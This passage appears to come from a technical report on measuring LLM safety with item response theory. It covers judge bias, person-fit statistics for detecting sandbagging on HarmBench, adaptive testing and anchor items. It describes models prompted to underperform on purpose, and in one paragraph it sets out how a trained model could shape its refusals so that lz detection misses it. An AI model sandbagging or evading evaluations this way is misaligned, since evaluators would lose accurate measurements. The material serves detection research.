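Repetition cannot correct a judge that is consistently stricter or more lenient than the one used in calibration. Zhang and colleagues rescored three models with other judges and reported how the share of unsafe responses changed, in percentage points:

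| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −1.1 | +3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Switching the judge to Claude raised GPT-4o mini's unsafe share from 6.6 to 9.7 percent, an increase of almost half. Gemini also rated GPT-4o mini less safe than GPT-5.2 had, but rated the other two models safer. One would expect this pattern if GPT-5.2 were lenient toward models from its own developer, though a single GPT model is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues treat their checks as evidence against an overall judge bias. Two of these checks agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 and 97 percent of 300 responses. But disagreement on 3 to 7 percent of responses is large when only 7 percent are unsafe.

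### Checking for deliberate changes of behavior

A model that recognizes a test might act more cautiously than usual, or hide what it knows. Researchers call this sandbagging. Person-fit statistics can sometimes detect it, because they measure how plausible a pattern of responses is for a model with a given trait. The most common one, lz, starts from the log-likelihood of the responses,

l = Σ[x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)],

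where P comes from the estimated trait and the fitted item parameters. It then subtracts the expected value of l and divides by its standard deviation:

lz = (l − E[l]) / √Var[l].

As van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000) explain in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, a large negative value means that the pattern is improbable. Take a model that should pass each of five easy items with probability 0.9 and each of five hard items with probability 0.1. Here are three ways to pass five of the ten:

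| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | lz |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 2 | −3.16 |

If the items have equal discriminations, all three patterns give the same trait estimate. Only the person-fit statistic distinguishes them.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested lz on 196 HarmBench items. They used system prompts to tell models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item (uniform), only to the model's weakest category of harm (targeted), or only when a trigger phrase appeared (triggered). They flagged a run if lz was −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that flags 10 percent of 171 models without such instructions.

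| Scope | Runs flagged by lz | Typical change in estimated trait |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted or triggered | 90% and 97% | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Uniform | 35% | 1.69 |

Uniform caution is hard to detect with lz because it looks like the ordinary behavior of a stricter model. But it shifts the trait estimate a long way, so the team also compared each model's estimate from 40 items with an earlier estimate for the same model. This comparison flagged 84 percent of the uniform runs. Together, the two methods detected between 94 and 97 percent of runs in every scope. The 10 percent false-positive rate applies to lz alone, and adding the comparison can only raise it.

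Even a 10 percent false-alarm rate is high if sandbagging is rare. If one model in 100 sandbags selectively, an auditor can expect about ten false alarms for each correct one, so a flag justifies a closer look at the model but little more.

The auditor also has to set the cutoff using real models. *Efficient corrections for standardized person fit statistics* explains that lz and similar statistics follow a standard normal distribution only if the true trait is known and the test has infinitely many items. A cutoff of −0.87 would flag 19 percent of ordinary models under that distribution, but the observed rate was 10 percent.

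A flag also does not identify the cause of the misfit. Meijer notes in *Robustness of person-fit decisions in computerized adaptive testing* that a verdict of fit or misfit may not give enough information for a diagnosis. A model that readily reproduces song lyrics but refuses other harmful requests could be flagged on HarmBench only because refusal involves more than one trait. Bad translations and judge errors can also produce flags.

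The most important limit of these experiments is that the models were following a prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test a model trained to evade detection, which they say might be harder to catch. In principle, a model with access to the item parameters could decline each request with the probability that the 2PL gives for a stricter trait level than its own. Its lz would then look normal, and an earlier estimate would expose the change only if the model had behaved honestly at the time.

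### Why adaptive tests weaken person-fit

The HarmBench experiment used a fixed set of items with a wide range of difficulties. An adaptive test instead selects items that the model has about an even chance of passing. These items provide almost no information about person-fit because, as Bergstrom (1990) explains in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, no answer is surprising when right and wrong answers are equally probable.

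When P = 0.5 for every item, each response adds ln 0.5 to the log-likelihood, whether or not the model passes. All patterns of ten responses then have l = −6.93, so the variance is zero and lz is undefined. In the ten-item example, where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the most plausible pattern in the table is 6,561 times as probable as the least plausible one. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, it would be only 5 times as probable.

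Real adaptive tests do not reach this extreme. Hirose (2025) points out in *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade* that the pass probability may not approach 0.5 unless the test has enough items. A short test therefore includes some items far from the model's level, but too few for a reliable check.

Bergstrom suggests comparing the overall pass rate with the rate expected from the selected items. This would rarely catch a sandbagging model, because chance alone moves the pass rate by about 9 percentage points with 30 items, and after extra refusals the algorithm selects items that the model is less likely to decline.

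Psychometricians have also developed statistics for adaptive tests. Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer describe cumulative sums (CUSUM), which add up the differences x − P in the order the items were given and reset whenever the total changes sign. A long run of unexpected passes or failures produces a large sum. In *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (2001), these procedures detected misfit better than other statistics did.

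The method suits people, who may get tired or start guessing partway through a test. A language model usually receives each item in a new conversation, with no memory of earlier items, so it cannot change its behavior halfway through. An evaluator could instead group the items by subject before calculating the sums. A model that refuses everything about cybercrime but behaves normally on other subjects would then produce a long run of unexpected refusals.

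A simpler check is to give every model the same block of easy items. Suppose the block has 20 knowledge questions that a model at the tested model's level should answer correctly 95 percent of the time. The tested model would get five or more wrong by chance in only about one in 400 tests, so that many errors would suggest that it is hiding knowledge, refusing or failing to follow the format. The block makes the test somewhat less precise for its length, because with a discrimination of 1.5, its 20 questions provide about as much information as four well-matched ones. For refusal, the block also needs borderline requests that most models answer, because an overly cautious model would decline them.

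Similar checks exist for people. *Detection of aberrant testing behaviour in unproctored CAT via a verification test* (2025) examines using a paper test to check the results of an unsupervised adaptive test.

### Anchor items and recalibration

When all the models in a new generation pass more items, either the models have become safer or the items have become easier. Evaluators cannot tell which from the responses alone, because raising every θ by 0.5 has the same effect on θ − b as lowering every b by 0.5. They therefore use anchor items, whose parameters they assume have not changed, to put old and new models on one scale. They can then re-estimate the parameters of the other items.

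The assumption is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues used a standard search method that removes unsuitable prompts step by step, and found no anchors across ten languages. They instead used the 40 prompts that behaved most alike in English and the other languages, and allowed these prompts' τ to differ slightly from zero. A separate DIF test still flagged each anchor in three of the nine other languages on average, compared with 5.6 for the remaining candidates.

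They also simulated data in which they knew which prompts had changed. The table gives the share of the 40 chosen anchors that were unsuitable. In the middle column, the sizes and directions of the changes follow the real data, where 59 percent of the changes made prompts harder.

| Prompts that changed | Equal numbers harder and easier | Realistic mixture | All harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
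| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

If half the prompts become harder together, the method does worse than choosing anchors at random. Changes between model generations could easily be this one-sided, because developers train new models against known weaknesses. Choosing anchors by their statistics alone is therefore risky. It would be safer to include items that developers have never seen, and to have people confirm that each item's meaning and scoring rule are unchanged.

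A rough check is possible with a single new model. Suppose it answers 40 anchor items and 40 other items, all well matched to it and with a discrimination of 1.5. If the fitted parameters hold, the estimates from the two sets should differ by more than about 0.6 in only 5 percent of cases. A larger gap suggests that one of the sets no longer behaves as it did in calibration.

Finding out which items have changed requires more models. If an item's discrimination is still 1.5 and the anchors have already established the models' traits, 20 new models with traits near the item's difficulty are enough to estimate that difficulty with a standard error of about 0.30. They should come from several families, for the same reason as in the original calibration. An evaluator testing the first model of a new generation won't have these other models yet, so they have to rely mainly on the anchors and should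 report the anchor-based estimate separately.
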